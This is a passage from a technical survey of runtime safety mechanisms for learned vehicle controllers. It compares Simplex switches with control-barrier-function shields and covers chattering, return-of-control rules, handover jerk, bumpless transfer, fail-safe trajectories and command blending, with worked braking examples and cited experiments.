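This is a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. Computers solve small ones quickly. The constraint is linear because, in the models this method covers, the rate ḣ depends linearly on the command. Engineers can add one constraint for the obstacle, one for the lane edge and so on. Ames and colleagues applied such programs to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in simulation. Their cruise control treated the safe distance as a hard constraint and the driver's chosen speed as a soft one, which the program could miss if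 the two conflicted.

With a single barrier constraint and no actuator limits, the program has an explicit solution. As *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) shows, the shield adds a correction to the requested command in the direction that raises ḣ fastest. In the braking example, there is only one direction to go. If α(h) = γh for some constant γ, the shield outputs whichever is lower, the requested acceleration or

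6(γh/v − 1)

The guarantee holds only if the barrier function responds to the command and the program always has a solution. The gap d alone fails the first condition because it closes at the current speed, which no pedal can change instantly. Ravaioli and colleagues handle such cases with high-order barrier functions, which place a similar limit on the second derivative. The margin d − v²/12 meets both conditions. Full braking keeps it constant, so at least one command always satisfies the constraint. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that the program may have no solution when safety constraints conflict with each other or with the actuator limits.

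The formulas above assume that the shield corrects the command continuously, whereas *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) notes that most real shields work in steps. The stepwise version of the condition is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − λ) h(current state)

so the margin may shrink by at most a fraction λ per step. The proof, given in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025), takes one line: after k steps the margin is at least (1 − λ)^k times its initial value, which is never negative. *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also admits λ = 1. In that case the condition only requires the next state to be safe, which is the test that produced +0.49 m/s². The stepwise condition has a drawback: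 the next margin may depend on the command in a nonlinear way, and the problem can then be too slow to solve in real time.

### The braking example with a shield

A projection with λ = 1 makes the smallest possible correction in each cycle, but the ride can still be rough. At a gap of 35.5 m, it lets the car accelerate at 0.49 m/s², which uses up the whole margin. One cycle later, the car is at the edge of the safe set, where −6 m/s² is the only safe command, so the acceleration drops by 6.5 m/s² within a tenth of a second. When the Simplex switch replaces +1 with −6, the drop is 7 m/s², a difference passengers would hardly notice.

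The result changes if the margin may shrink by at most 10% per step. At a constant 20 m/s, the car loses 2 m of margin per step, so it needs a margin of at least 20 m to hold its speed, which corresponds to a gap of 53.3 m. At a gap of 43.3 m, the margin is 10 m and may shrink by only 1 m in the next step, so the car must brake at about 3 m/s². The following table shows the command the car receives at 20 m/s when the learned driver requests +1 m/s².

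| Gap | Simplex switch | Projection, next state safe | Projection, 10% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 53.3 m | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 43.3 m | +1 | +1 | −3.0 |
| 35.5 m | −6 | +0.49 | −5.3 |
| 33.3 m | −6 | −6 | −6 |

Each row is a separate case at 20 m/s. A car under the 10% rule from 53.3 m slows down well before it reaches 35.5 m. If the learned driver never brakes, the shield's braking builds up to about 3.7 m/s² after one second and 4.9 m/s² after two, changing by at most 0.6 m/s² per cycle during that time. The braking stays below 6 m/s² because full braking would keep the margin constant, and the rule always allows the margin to shrink a little.

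A "minimal" correction is therefore gentle only if the barrier condition makes the shield act early. "Minimal" refers to the difference between the requested and corrected commands in one cycle, and a series of minimal corrections can still end in an emergency stop. However, a shield that acts early also interferes when the car could still stop easily. With the 10% rule, it first reduces the +1 m/s² request at a gap of 56.7 m, compared with 35.7 m for the switch. This interference matters less if the learned driver brakes sensibly. For example, a driver that starts braking at a steady 3.5 m/s² about 59 m from the obstacle, and stops two metres short, never triggers the rule.

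*Safety with Agency* (2025), which develops a shield to assist human drivers in motorsport, also notes that a barrier function generally protects only part of the largest possible safe set, while a filter that overrides the driver only at the last moment can use the whole set. The braking example avoids this loss because its barrier function describes the largest safe set exactly. Engineers rarely have such a function for a car that steers among other vehicles.

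### Four designs in one simulation

Hobbs and colleagues also ran two barrier-function shields, which they call active set invariance filters, in the same simulation as the explicit and implicit Simplex monitors. The model is a double integrator, in which the command sets the vehicle's acceleration, which in turn changes its speed and position. The vehicle starts at rest 1.75 units from an obstacle and can accelerate or brake at up to 1 unit. Its primary controller always commands full acceleration.

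All four designs prevented the collision. Both switches let the vehicle accelerate fully and then commanded full braking, whereas both shields reduced the acceleration gradually and moved smoothly into braking. The shields stayed slightly further from the edge of the safe set because of the term α. The explicit and implicit shields behaved much alike, as did the two switches.

The two shields differ more in what engineers have to prepare. The explicit shield needs a function that describes a large safe set, but it is the only one of the four methods that needs no backup controller to compute its command. The implicit shield needs a smooth backup controller and a small backup set. In every cycle, it simulates the backup manoeuvre and calculates how a small change in the current state would alter each point along the simulated path, because the barrier constraint depends on these derivatives.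 An implicit Simplex switch only runs the simulation.

The comparison covers one scenario with a perfect model and an extremely reckless primary controller. It shows how each design intervenes, but how smoothly the shields act depends on the chosen function α. Hobbs and colleagues note that α sets the trade-off between a gradual response deep inside the safe set and an abrupt one near its edge. With a steep enough α, a shield would brake almost as suddenly as a switch. They also recommend a backup controller for cycles in which the quadratic program has no solution, so in practice even the explicit shield would have one.

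### Where a switch ends and a shield begins

If A(x) is the set of commands after which the car is still in S, and ψ(x) is the backup controller's command, then the formula for action replacement is the algorithm of the explicit Simplex monitor. A switch that makes a new decision in every cycle is therefore a replacement shield.

Researchers therefore group Simplex and shielding methods differently. Koenighofer and colleagues list Simplex designs among the methods for shielding continuous systems. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) groups Simplex switches and barrier-function shields under runtime assurance and treats masking as a separate technique.

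A switch and a shield differ clearly once the switch has a latch, which keeps the backup controller in charge until a release condition is met. Suppose the switch takes over at a gap of 35.5 m and brakes for one cycle, which leaves the car at 19.4 m/s with a gap of 33.5 m. The learned driver then proposes to brake at 4 m/s². A shield would allow this because it is safe, but a switch that latches until the car has stopped continues to brake at 6 m/s². A practical test is whether the mechanism ever rejects a command that passes its own safety check. If it does, it has taken authority away from the learned driver rather than only corrected an action.

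A latch and the water-tank shield both need memory, but they store different information. The tank's shield keeps track of the valve because the safety rule refers to it. A latch records that the learned driver has lost control, which has no bearing on whether the driver's next command is safe.

The designs also differ in where the substitute command comes from. A backup controller follows its own plan, such as stopping at the side of the road, whatever the learned driver requests. A projection picks the safe command closest to the learned driver's request, which is an advantage if the request was nearly right. But if a fault has frozen the network's output at +1 m/s², the shield will keep its commands as close to that meaningless request as safety permits for as long as the fault lasts.

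These differences do not always occur together. An automatic emergency brake that holds full braking until the car stops is a latched switch for the pedals, even if it leaves the steering to the driver. If it only raised the driver's braking to the necessary level in each cycle, it would be a projection shield.

A system that vetoes a lane change is a shield, because the learned driver may still choose any other manoeuvre. But if the learned driver chooses a manoeuvre only every two seconds, one veto affects the next 20 control cycles. A shield can also correct how a manoeuvre is carried out. In *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Method for Developing and Evaluating VRU Safety*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) use a learned component to make high-level decisions and a quadratic program with barrier constraints to carry them out.

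A system that checks whole trajectories can combine features of both designs. Black-Box Simplex takes its substitute from a separate backup controller and stores a plan, as a switch might, but it checks a new proposal from the learned driver in every cycle, as a shield does. Krasowski and colleagues describe a projection shield with a similar fallback. The shield searches for the action closest to the learned driver's request that can be followed by a sequence of actions leading to a safe end state, such as standing still. If it finds no such action, the car follows the rest of the last sequence it found until the search succeeds again or the car reaches the safe end state. During that time, the learned driver has no more influence over the car than it would after a Simplex switch had handed control to the backup controller.

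## Chattering and the return of control

After a Simplex switch gives control of the car to the backup controller, the system needs a rule for when to return it to the learned driver. The simplest rule, an unlatched release, returns control as soon as the monitor accepts the learned driver's command again. If the learned driver then repeats its mistake, the backup controller takes over again a moment later. Chattering is rapid, repeated alternation of this kind, either between two controllers or between corrected and uncorrected commands.

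### How chattering arises

Suppose the car in the braking example is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 36 m, and the learned driver requests +1 m/s² in every cycle. The switch accepts the first request, which leaves a safety margin of 0.33 m, and rejects the second. If the brakes deliver exactly the 6 m/s² that the safe set assumes, braking keeps the margin constant, so the backup controller brakes for 29 cycles in a row. The learned driver regains control only at 2.7 m/s, when a cycle of acceleration uses so little margin that the monitor can allow it.

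Now suppose the safe set includes a buffer for model errors: it still assumes 6 m/s², but full braking delivers 8 m/s². The margin then grows in every braking cycle, and the switch soon lets the learned driver back in:

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Margin (m) | Margin needed for +1 m/s² (m) | Controller in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 20.0 | 36.0 | 2.67 | 2.34 | learned driver |
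| 0.1 | 20.1 | 34.0 | 0.33 | 2.35 | backup |
| 0.2 | 19.3 | 32.0 | 0.98 | 2.26 | backup |
| 0.3 | 18.5 | 30.1 | 1.61 | 2.16 | backup |
| 0.4 | 17.7 | 28.3 | 2.22 | 2.07 | learned driver |
| 0.5 | 17.8 | 26.6 | 0.15 | 2.08 | backup |
| 0.6 | 17.0 | 24.8 | 0.73 | 1.99 | backup |
| 0.7 | 16.2 | 23.2 | 1.28 | 1.90 | backup |
| 0.8 | 15.4 | 21.6 | 1.81 | 1.80 | learned driver |

At 20 m/s, one cycle of acceleration reduces the margin by 2.3 m and one cycle of braking restores about 0.65 m, so it takes three or four braking cycles to offset each accelerating one. The car never leaves the safe set, but control switches 15 times in the first three seconds, and each switch changes the car's acceleration by 9 m/s².

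According to Hobbs and colleagues, chattering wears out actuators, interrupts other components on board, and makes the ride unpleasant. It can also undermine the safety guarantee, which depends on a model of the vehicle. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, point out that engineers usually fit this model to data without such rapid changes of command. The model may therefore be wrong about a chattering vehicle.

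### Latches, dwell times and thresholds

Hobbs and colleagues give several examples of when a latched switch can release: after a fixed time, once the vehicle reaches a particular configuration, or once a human operator has assessed the problem and handed control back. The original Simplex designs were at the strict end of this range. After one unrecoverable command, they disabled the main controller until someone re-enabled it by hand, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019).

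A dwell time is a minimum period before control can switch again. Suppose the backup controller in the braking example must keep control for at least one second each time. It brakes from 20.1 to 12.1 m/s, which raises the margin to 5.7 m. The learned driver then accelerates for three cycles before the monitor switches back to the backup controller, which brakes for another second. In the first three seconds, control switches four times instead of 15.

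The minimum dwell time must apply only to the backup controller. Under the model, the car is safe for as long as the backup controller drives, so keeping it in control longer does no harm. A minimum dwell time for the learned controller would prevent the monitor from intervening when it has to.

Hysteresis means using separate thresholds for taking control away and for giving it back. Suppose the switch hands control to the backup controller under the same condition as before but returns it to the learned driver only once the margin reaches 5 m. The backup controller brakes for nine cycles, the learned driver accelerates for three, and the backup controller takes over again at 13.2 m/s. From that speed, braking can no longer produce a 5 m margin. The car stops 4.3 m from the obstacle, and the learned driver never regains control. A fixed threshold can thus lock out the learned driver permanently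 at low speed, which engineers could avoid by lowering the threshold as the car slows.

### Why dwell time matters for stability

Control theorists also use dwell times to keep the system stable. A system that alternates between two controllers can become unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Each controller has its own Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls while that controller is driving. A state where one controller's function is low may be one where the other's is high, so each switch can undo some of the progress.

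A minimum dwell time ensures that the energy falls further between switches than it can rise at a switch. Suppose a switch can multiply the energy by at most μ, and the energy then decays as e^(−λt). The energy after each dwell period τ is lower than before the switch if

μe^(−λτ) < 1, or τ > ln(μ)/λ

If a switch can double the energy and λ is 1 per second, the dwell time must exceed 0.69 s.

Jäger and colleagues describe the alternative of proving that the energy decreases at each switch. Their switch returns control without a dwell time once the vehicle is inside a small ellipse around its path. They use the same energy measure for every path curvature, so a change in curvature cannot raise the energy. They also require the energy to fall to a set fraction of its value at the edge of the ellipse, which adds hysteresis.

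These arguments assume a suitable Lyapunov function for every controller involved, and nobody has one for the learned driver. A dwell time limits how often a Simplex switch can change controllers, but without that function it is not enough to prove that the car stabilizes while the learned driver repeatedly regains control. The safety proof is unaffected because the monitor still checks each command.

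### The Neural Simplex rule

A dwell time and a margin threshold both ignore whether the learned driver is about to make the same mistake again. Phan and colleagues built that question into their return rule. Their Neural Simplex Architecture, which also retrains the network while the backup controller is in charge, simulates the vehicle under the learned controller for the next T steps. It returns control only if none of the simulated commands would trigger the switch to the backup controller:

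return control at time t if the forward trigger is false at t, t + 1, …, t + T

They also propose a simpler rule that returns control once the vehicle is far enough from the states in which the forward trigger fires. They used it on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among obstacles. The rover gave control back only when every distance sensor read at least

m · v_max · Δt + d_safe + d_brake + ε

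Here v_max is the top speed of 0.8 m/s, Δt is the 0.1 s control step, d_safe is the required clearance of 0.2 m, d_brake is the 0.2 m needed to stop from top speed, and ε is a 0.01 m allowance for parts of an obstacle that the sensors might miss. With m = 5, the threshold is 0.81 m. At top speed the rover covers 0.08 m per step, so the forward trigger cannot fire for at least the next four steps.

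Both rules require more than the forward trigger being false, so control never returns when the trigger would immediately switch it back, though another switch can still happen later. The choice of rule does not affect safety, because the monitor keeps checking after control returns. Phan and colleagues found that the exact values of T and the distance made little difference to how their systems behaved.

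In the braking example with T = 10, the backup controller would brake for 1.8 s before the simulation predicted 11 acceptable cycles of acceleration. The following table compares the return rules. The last column covers a different learned driver, which requests +1 m/s² twice and brakes at 6 m/s² after that.

| Return rule | Changes of control in first 3 s | Backup time in first 3 s | Backup time after one rejected command |
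|---|---|---|---|
| Unlatched | 15 | 2.2 s | 0.1 s |
| Dwell time of 1 s | 4 | 2.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Margin of at least 5 m | 3 | 2.6 s | 0.9 s |
| Latched until standstill | 2 | 2.6 s | 2.6 s |
| Look-ahead of 10 steps | 2 | 1.8 s | 0.1 s |

If the driver always accelerates, the backup is in control for about the same time under each rule, because the obstacle forces the car to brake for most of the three seconds anyway. A latch or a dwell time mainly hinders a driver that has already corrected itself. In this example such a driver would have braked too, but on a real road it might have used that second to steer around the obstacle.

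The look-ahead rule does best in the table, but only because the simulation of the learned driver is perfect. A network that drives from camera images would need simulated images of the road ahead, which are much harder to produce than a predicted speed and gap.

In Phan and colleagues' rover experiment, the switch fired in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the backup controller was in charge for 70,974 steps, an average of 156 steps, or almost 16 seconds, per affected run. Runs with the initial network alone lasted 139 steps on average. Both the return rule and the backup controller's behaviour contributed to these long periods. The backup controller stopped the rover, picked a safe direction at random and drove that way until the rule let the network back in. Phan and colleagues did not test other return rules on the rover, so their figures do not separate the two causes.

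### Which design chatters?

Researchers disagree about whether switches or shields cause chattering. Hobbs and colleagues attribute it to switches and write that a filter which picks the nearest safe command by optimisation "eliminates the effect of chatter". Jäger and colleagues attribute it to barrier-function filters, arguing that small fluctuations in the state near the edge of the safe set repeatedly turn the safety constraint on and off. This is one of their reasons for preferring Simplex, but they take the claim from earlier work and did not measure the effect themselves.

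The disagreement is partly about what "chatter" means. Hobbs and colleagues say a mechanism chatters if its output does not vary smoothly with the state and the requested command, so even a single switch from +1 to −6 m/s² counts. Jäger and colleagues use the word to mean repeated, high-frequency changes.

The braking example supports Hobbs and colleagues when the only fault is a steady model error. Suppose the brakes always deliver a third more deceleration than commanded, so that a command of −6 m/s² again produces −8 m/s². A projection shield that only requires the next state to be safe lets the first +1 m/s² command through. It then commands −5.0, −4.3, −4.5 and −4.4 m/s², and stays close to −4.5 m/s² after that. Under the same conditions, the unlatched switch kept alternating because it had no command between acceleration and full braking.

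The claim by Jäger and colleagues is more plausible when measurements are noisy. At 20 m/s, an error of one metre in the measured gap changes this shield's command by about 3 m/s², so noise of 0.3 m either way can shift the braking command by up to 0.9 m/s² either way in every cycle. With the barrier condition that lets the margin shrink by at most 10% per step, the same noise changes the command by only 0.09 m/s². An error of a few centimetres can make a switch near its threshold change the command by 7 m/s². A noisy shield therefore does jitter, and how much depends on the barrier condition, but an unlatched switch is worse.

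However, Jäger and colleagues compared filters with a latched switch, which keeps the backup controller in charge until the vehicle has recovered, so a small fluctuation cannot return control to the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues also describe latching, but their claim about chatter concerns a mechanism that may choose either controller at any time. Each claim is reasonable for the version of the rival design it concerns.

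Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, compared an unlatched switch with two projection filters using the same safe set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis calculates a value V(x) for each state: the closest the vehicle will come to an obstacle if it steers as well as possible and disturbances are as bad as possible. A positive value means that the vehicle can stay safe. The three designs use this value differently:

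- The switch applies the safest possible command when V reaches zero.
- The smooth switch also waits until V reaches zero, but then applies the safe command closest to the requested one.
- The blending filter corrects commands earlier by limiting how fast V may fall, as a barrier function does. A constant γ sets the limit: V may fall at a rate of at most γV.

In simulations of a blimp among obstacles, the switch produced high jerk in the commands, and both projection filters reduced it. The blending filter also kept the blimp clear of all obstacles. The two designs that intervened only at the last moment let the blimp cut slightly into the obstacles, because a computer with finite time steps reacts a little late. In a related simulation of a rocket landing, the safest-command controller had low jerk when it flew the rocket alone. The high jerk came from switching in and out of that controller.

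Borquez and colleagues then tested the designs on a small wheeled robot, with both switches set to act slightly before V reached zero. The robot avoided the obstacles in every case, and the smooth switch again produced less jerk than the plain one. The blending filter with γ = 0.5 kept the robot furthest from the obstacles but produced more jerk than with γ = 2, so acting earlier did not always make the motion smoother. Borquez and colleagues recommend blending with a high γ. These experiments support Hobbs and colleagues' ranking of unlatched designs but did not include a latched switch.

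### When a barrier function stops responding

Barrier-function filters have another weakness that does not depend on noise. A real filter holds each command until the next cycle, which causes trouble in states where the command has little immediate effect on the barrier function. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024) calls the filter inactive in such states because it passes on any command the actuators can carry out.

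The ellipse from the lane-keeping example has such states. If the barrier function is h = 1 − V, where V is the Lyapunov function from that example, a commanded sideways acceleration u changes V at the rate

(0.2x₁ + 2.2x₂)u

Here x₁ is the offset from the lane centre and x₂ is the sideways speed. The rate is zero whenever x₂ = −x₁/11. At the widest point of the ellipse, where x₁ is about 0.92, the car is drifting slowly back towards the centre, and the filter accepts even u = +1, the strongest push outwards. If that command lasts 0.1 s, the car moves just outside the ellipse, with V at about 1.004. With α(h) = h, the filter must then change the command from +1 to −0.18 in a single cycle.

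The barrier function in the braking example responds in proportion to the car's speed, so it becomes unresponsive only when the car has almost stopped. More complicated safe sets usually have this problem too. Brunke and colleagues cite a proof that any bounded safe set described by a single smooth barrier function contains states where the function does not respond.

Faster updates do not always help. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* describes a simulation in which, even with 1,000 updates a second, the system left its elliptical safe set when it reached the states where the filter was inactive.

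One remedy from the same paper adds a second term to the quantity that the filter minimises:

½‖u − u_L‖² + (r / 2‖L_g h‖²) ‖u − u_B‖²

Here u_L is the learned driver's command, u_B is the backup controller's, ‖L_g h‖ measures how strongly the command affects the barrier function, and r is a weight. As the barrier function becomes less responsive to the command, the second term grows and pulls the output towards the backup command. When ‖L_g h‖ falls below a set limit, the filter uses only the backup command, as a Simplex switch would. If the backup controller does not steer the vehicle out of this unresponsive region, it keeps control for ever, which can also happen with a Simplex switch.

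Brunke and colleagues instead describe the safe set with several barrier functions, chosen so that at least one always responds. They also derive a maximum time between updates that keeps the system safe. In a test with a real quadrotor, a filter with one barrier function chattered and let the quadrotor leave the safe set, while a filter with several kept it inside. The drawback is that the new safe set is smaller, because it has to fit inside the original one.

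### Filters that look further ahead

A filter can also chatter because it minimises only the current correction, which is the difference between the requested and corrected commands for the next step. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied this in predictive safety filters, which are projection shields that also plan a way to a safe end state. The standard version lets the vehicle come very close to the limit, makes a large correction, and then lets the controller approach the limit again. This happened in simulation even with a very accurate model.

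Their multi-step filter minimises the corrections over the next M steps together:

minimise Σ w(j) ‖u_L(j) − u(j)‖², for j = 0, …, M − 1

Here u_L(j) is the command the controller is likely to request j steps from now, u(j) is the corrected command, and the weight w(j) = 0.85^j makes later corrections count for less. The filter predicts the requests by simulating the controller on a model of the vehicle, much as the look-ahead rule in Neural Simplex does.

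They tested the filter on a small drone whose controller tried to fly back and forth up to 1.5 m either side of the centre. The filter had to keep the drone within 0.75 m of the centre and below 0.5 m/s. Another version of the filter kept the one-step objective but added a penalty for changing the command quickly. The table gives averages over five flights with each version.

| Filter | Rate of change of commands (m/s) | Largest correction (m) | Steps corrected, out of 497 |
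|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 30.3 | 0.46 | 76 |
| One step with penalty | 15.9 | 0.44 | 299 |
| M = 2 | 23.2 | 0.45 | 81 |
| M = 5 | 13.7 | 0.42 | 175 |
| M = 10 | 6.2 | 0.30 | 194 |

With M = 10, the rate of change fell by 80%, and the drone's oscillation near the limit shrank from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. Without a filter, the rate was 2.6 m/s, but the drone broke its limits. To produce this smoother flight, the M = 10 filter corrected 39% of the commands instead of 15%, although the corrections were smaller overall. In the simulations, looking ahead 10 steps also increased the computing time per command by about 60%.

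The drone's controller was conventional, but the simulations also included two neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. In simulated tests with a pole balanced on a cart, the multi-step filter reduced the rate of change by up to 73%. In the same tests, the penalty for quick changes had the further drawback of altering a rapid but entirely safe series of commands, which the multi-step filter left unchanged.

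## What happens at the moment of handover

Even a single change of control can cause a handover transient, a jump in steering, braking or vehicle motion. It can have four causes. The backup controller's first command may differ sharply from the learned driver's last one. The backup controller's internal state, such as a running total of past errors or a planned path, may not match what the car is doing. The monitor and the brakes take time to respond, so the car travels further before the backup command takes effect. Finally, the switch may interrupt a manoeuvre, for example while the car is straddling two lanes.

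### The jump in the command

When the Simplex switch in the braking example takes over, the acceleration goes from +1 to −6 m/s² within one 0.1 s cycle, which is a jerk (rate of change of acceleration) of 70 m/s³. For comparison, Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, limited the jerk of their BMW test car to 10 m/s³. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses 12.65 m/s³ in a reference model of braking.

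With a jerk limit of 10 m/s³, the car needs 0.7 s to go from accelerating at 1 m/s² to braking at 6 m/s². In that time it covers 13.67 m and slows only from 20 to 18.25 m/s. It then needs another 27.76 m to stop, so the whole stop takes 41.4 m, compared with 33.3 m if full braking began immediately. The monitor has to allow for these extra 8 m, or the backup controller will take over too late to stop the car in time.

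A delay before the brakes respond has a similar effect. Pek and Althoff assume a reaction time of 0.3 s for braking. The following table shows the effect of both for a car travelling at 20 m/s that keeps accelerating at 1 m/s² until the brakes respond. The last column gives the smallest gap at which the monitor can accept another cycle at +1 m/s².

| Braking | Stopping distance | Gap needed to accept +1 m/s² |
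|---|---|---|
| Full braking at once | 33.3 m | 35.7 m |
| Full braking after 0.3 s | 40.4 m | 42.8 m |
| Jerk limit of 10 m/s³ | 41.4 m | 43.8 m |
| Both | 48.6 m | 51.0 m |

Designers have some choice over the jerk limit, unlike the delay, which is a property of the car. If the limit is set for comfort and the brakes could respond faster, the monitor takes control from the learned driver 8 m earlier than necessary. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the same trade-off for emergency manoeuvres in general. The more comfortable the manoeuvre is, the more often the car has to use it.

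A jerk limit also makes the safe set harder to describe, because the stopping distance depends on the car's current acceleration as well as its speed. A car that is already braking at 3 m/s² when the monitor fires needs only 34.8 m to stop. *Vision Zero* (2019) simplifies the calculation by assuming that the car can drop to zero acceleration as soon as it releases the throttle, so only the braking has to build up gradually. In the example, this assumption would reduce the extra distance from 8.1 to 5.9 m.

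### Keeping the backup controller ready

Unlike the backup controller in the braking example, a steering controller usually has memory, so its internal state can be wrong. Suppose the backup controller keeps the car in its lane with a steering command that has two parts, one proportional to the car's current offset from the lane centre and one proportional to the offset accumulated over time. The accumulated part, called the integrator, corrects for steady influences such as a crosswind.

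Suppose the learned driver holds the car 0.3 m to one side for a minute. The waiting backup controller measures this error but cannot correct it, so its integrator grows to 18 metre-seconds. If each metre-second adds 0.05° of steering, the backup controller will turn the front wheels an extra 0.9° when it takes over. At 20 m/s, in a car with 2.7 m between the axles, this produces a sideways acceleration of about 2.3 m/s².

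Bumpless transfer is the name for methods that prevent such a jump. In the version that MathWorks documents for its controller software, the waiting controller runs in a tracking mode. It continually adjusts its integrator so that its output equals the command that is actually driving the machine. If e is the current error, K the proportional gain and u_L the learned driver's command, the integrator is set to

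I = u_L − Ke

and the backup controller's command, Ke + I, then starts out equal to u_L.

In another method, each controller computes only the change in the command, and a shared integrator adds up the changes. Switching controllers then affects how the command develops afterwards but not its current value. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) reports an experiment in which control passed smoothly between two such controllers, both in a steady state and while the system was still settling. For controllers with a more complicated memory, *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) computes the incoming controller's starting state from recent signals.

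These methods suit switches between two working controllers. In a safety switch, the monitor has just rejected the command that bumpless transfer would preserve. If a fault has turned the steering fully left, a backup controller in tracking mode would start with the steering fully left. In the braking example, it would start at +1 m/s² and change gradually from there, which is the build-up that lengthened the stop by 8 m. Engineers can still use bumpless transfer if the monitor includes the transition in its prediction. They could also align the integrator with the average steering over the past several seconds, which preserves the correction for a crosswind and mostly ignores a sudden fault.

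The racing software in *er.autopilot 1.0* (2023) has an easier task. It runs two controllers in parallel and switches to the simpler one if the preferred controller finds no solution or sends its commands too slowly. During the switch, the software interpolates between the two sets of commands to avoid a sudden change. Interpolating is reasonable when the old command is only out of date, but it would be risky if that command were steering the car towards a wall.

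### Fail-safe trajectories

During a lane change, the backup controller may have no good simple option. Pek and Althoff's BMW is 2.17 m wide and their lanes are 3.5 m wide, so the car is in both lanes for 2.17 m of the 3.5 m it moves sideways. If the monitor triggers then and the backup controller just brakes, the car stops across the lane marking. Steering back may be impossible because another car has filled the gap, but a backup controller that always aims for the centre of the nearest lane could steer back anyway.

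Pek and Althoff avoid this problem by planning the emergency manoeuvre before the car needs it. The ordinary planner, which can be a neural network, proposes an intended trajectory. The safety system predicts every movement that other road users could legally make and finds the last point on the intended trajectory from which the car could still avoid all of them. It then plans a fail-safe trajectory from that point to a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place. The car may follow the intended trajectory only if the safety system finds such a fail-safe trajectory.

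The rest works as in Black-Box Simplex. If the system cannot verify a new combination of intended and fail-safe trajectories, the car keeps to the previous combination until a new one passes. Under this scheme, a car would begin a lane change only if the system had already verified that, after the first part, the car could safely complete the change, return to its lane or stop. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies the same rule to road users that the car cannot yet see.

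The fail-safe trajectory also starts in the state the car will be in at handover. Pek and Althoff's planner tracks acceleration and jerk along the road, as well as the path's curvature and how fast it changes, so the emergency manoeuvre can join the path the car is already driving without a jump in the pedal or steering inputs. The planner also penalises hard braking and high jerk, but because the manoeuvre starts at the last safe moment, there is often little time to reduce them.

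Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with the BMW, and the car remained safe in all of them. In one, they replaced the ordinary planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. It accelerated the car to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped the car directly in front of it. In another, a simulated pedestrian stepped into the road. The car swerved completely into the next lane, passed the pedestrian and then braked to a standstill. The manoeuvre started smoothly, but its sideways acceleration reached 4.8 m/s², the highest in any of the experiments.

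Pek and Althoff recorded a human driver on a 17 km route near Munich and ran the checks afterwards to find out how often such a system would intervene. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) would have triggered a fail-safe trajectory. About half of these interventions were unjustified, mostly because the prediction did not yet include right-of-way rules. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by 30%. Few of the unjustified interventions would have ended in a full stop, because the car could leave the fail-safe trajectory partway through.

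### Traffic behind

A handover that stops the car in time can still cause a rear-end collision. Suppose another car follows at 20 m/s, and its driver starts braking at 6 m/s² one second after the car in front does. If the front car brakes fully at once, it stops in 33.3 m, while the follower needs 53.3 m and must therefore start at least 20 m behind. If the front car's braking builds up at 10 m/s³, it stops in 41.4 m, and the follower needs a gap of only 11.9 m. A follower 15 m behind would hit the front car if it braked fully at once, but would stop about 3 m short of it with the gradual braking. The jerk limit means the learned driver must hand over about 8 m earlier, but it also reduces the gap the follower needs by about 8 m.

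Few safety proofs for the car in front include this benefit. Pek and Althoff's planner accounts for cars behind it only when changing lanes, because traffic rules require followers in its own lane to keep a safe distance. It guarantees that the automated car will not *cause* a collision, and if one happens, the car's makers can show that someone else broke a rule. If the driver behind is careless, this protects passengers less than a guarantee that no collision will occur. It also makes false alarms more serious, since they expose the car to a rear-end collision when there is no danger ahead.

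### Blending the two commands

Blending replaces the sudden change with a weighted average of the two controllers' commands:

u = (1 − s) · u_L + s · u_B

Here u_L is the learned driver's command, u_B is the backup controller's, and the weight s rises from 0 to 1 as the backup controller takes over. If both commands are within the limits of the steering and brakes, their weighted average usually is too. In the braking example, a weighted average of two safe accelerations is also safe, because the safe accelerations form an unbroken range.

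Steering around an obstacle is different, because blending two safe plans can cause a collision. Suppose a car 2 m wide approaches an obstacle 1.5 m wide in the middle of the road. To clear it, the centre of the car must pass at least 1.75 m to the left or right of the obstacle's centre. The learned driver plans to pass 2 m to the left and the backup controller 2 m to the right. An equal blend steers the car straight into the obstacle, and any other fixed weight between about 0.06 and 0.94 also leads to a collision. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) makes the same point about averaging a human operator's safe trajectory with a machine's.

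*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) describes an inattentive driver who looks up, wrongly believes that the automated car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. A pure switch would give the driver full control, which could be catastrophic on a busy road. Blending the driver's input with the automation's is also unsafe in this case, unless the system has a collision guard, which checks inputs for safety and ignores the unsafe ones. But with a guard, a car that has to merge into heavy traffic may never move, because the automation overrides the driver for as long as it finds no route that it rates as safe enough.

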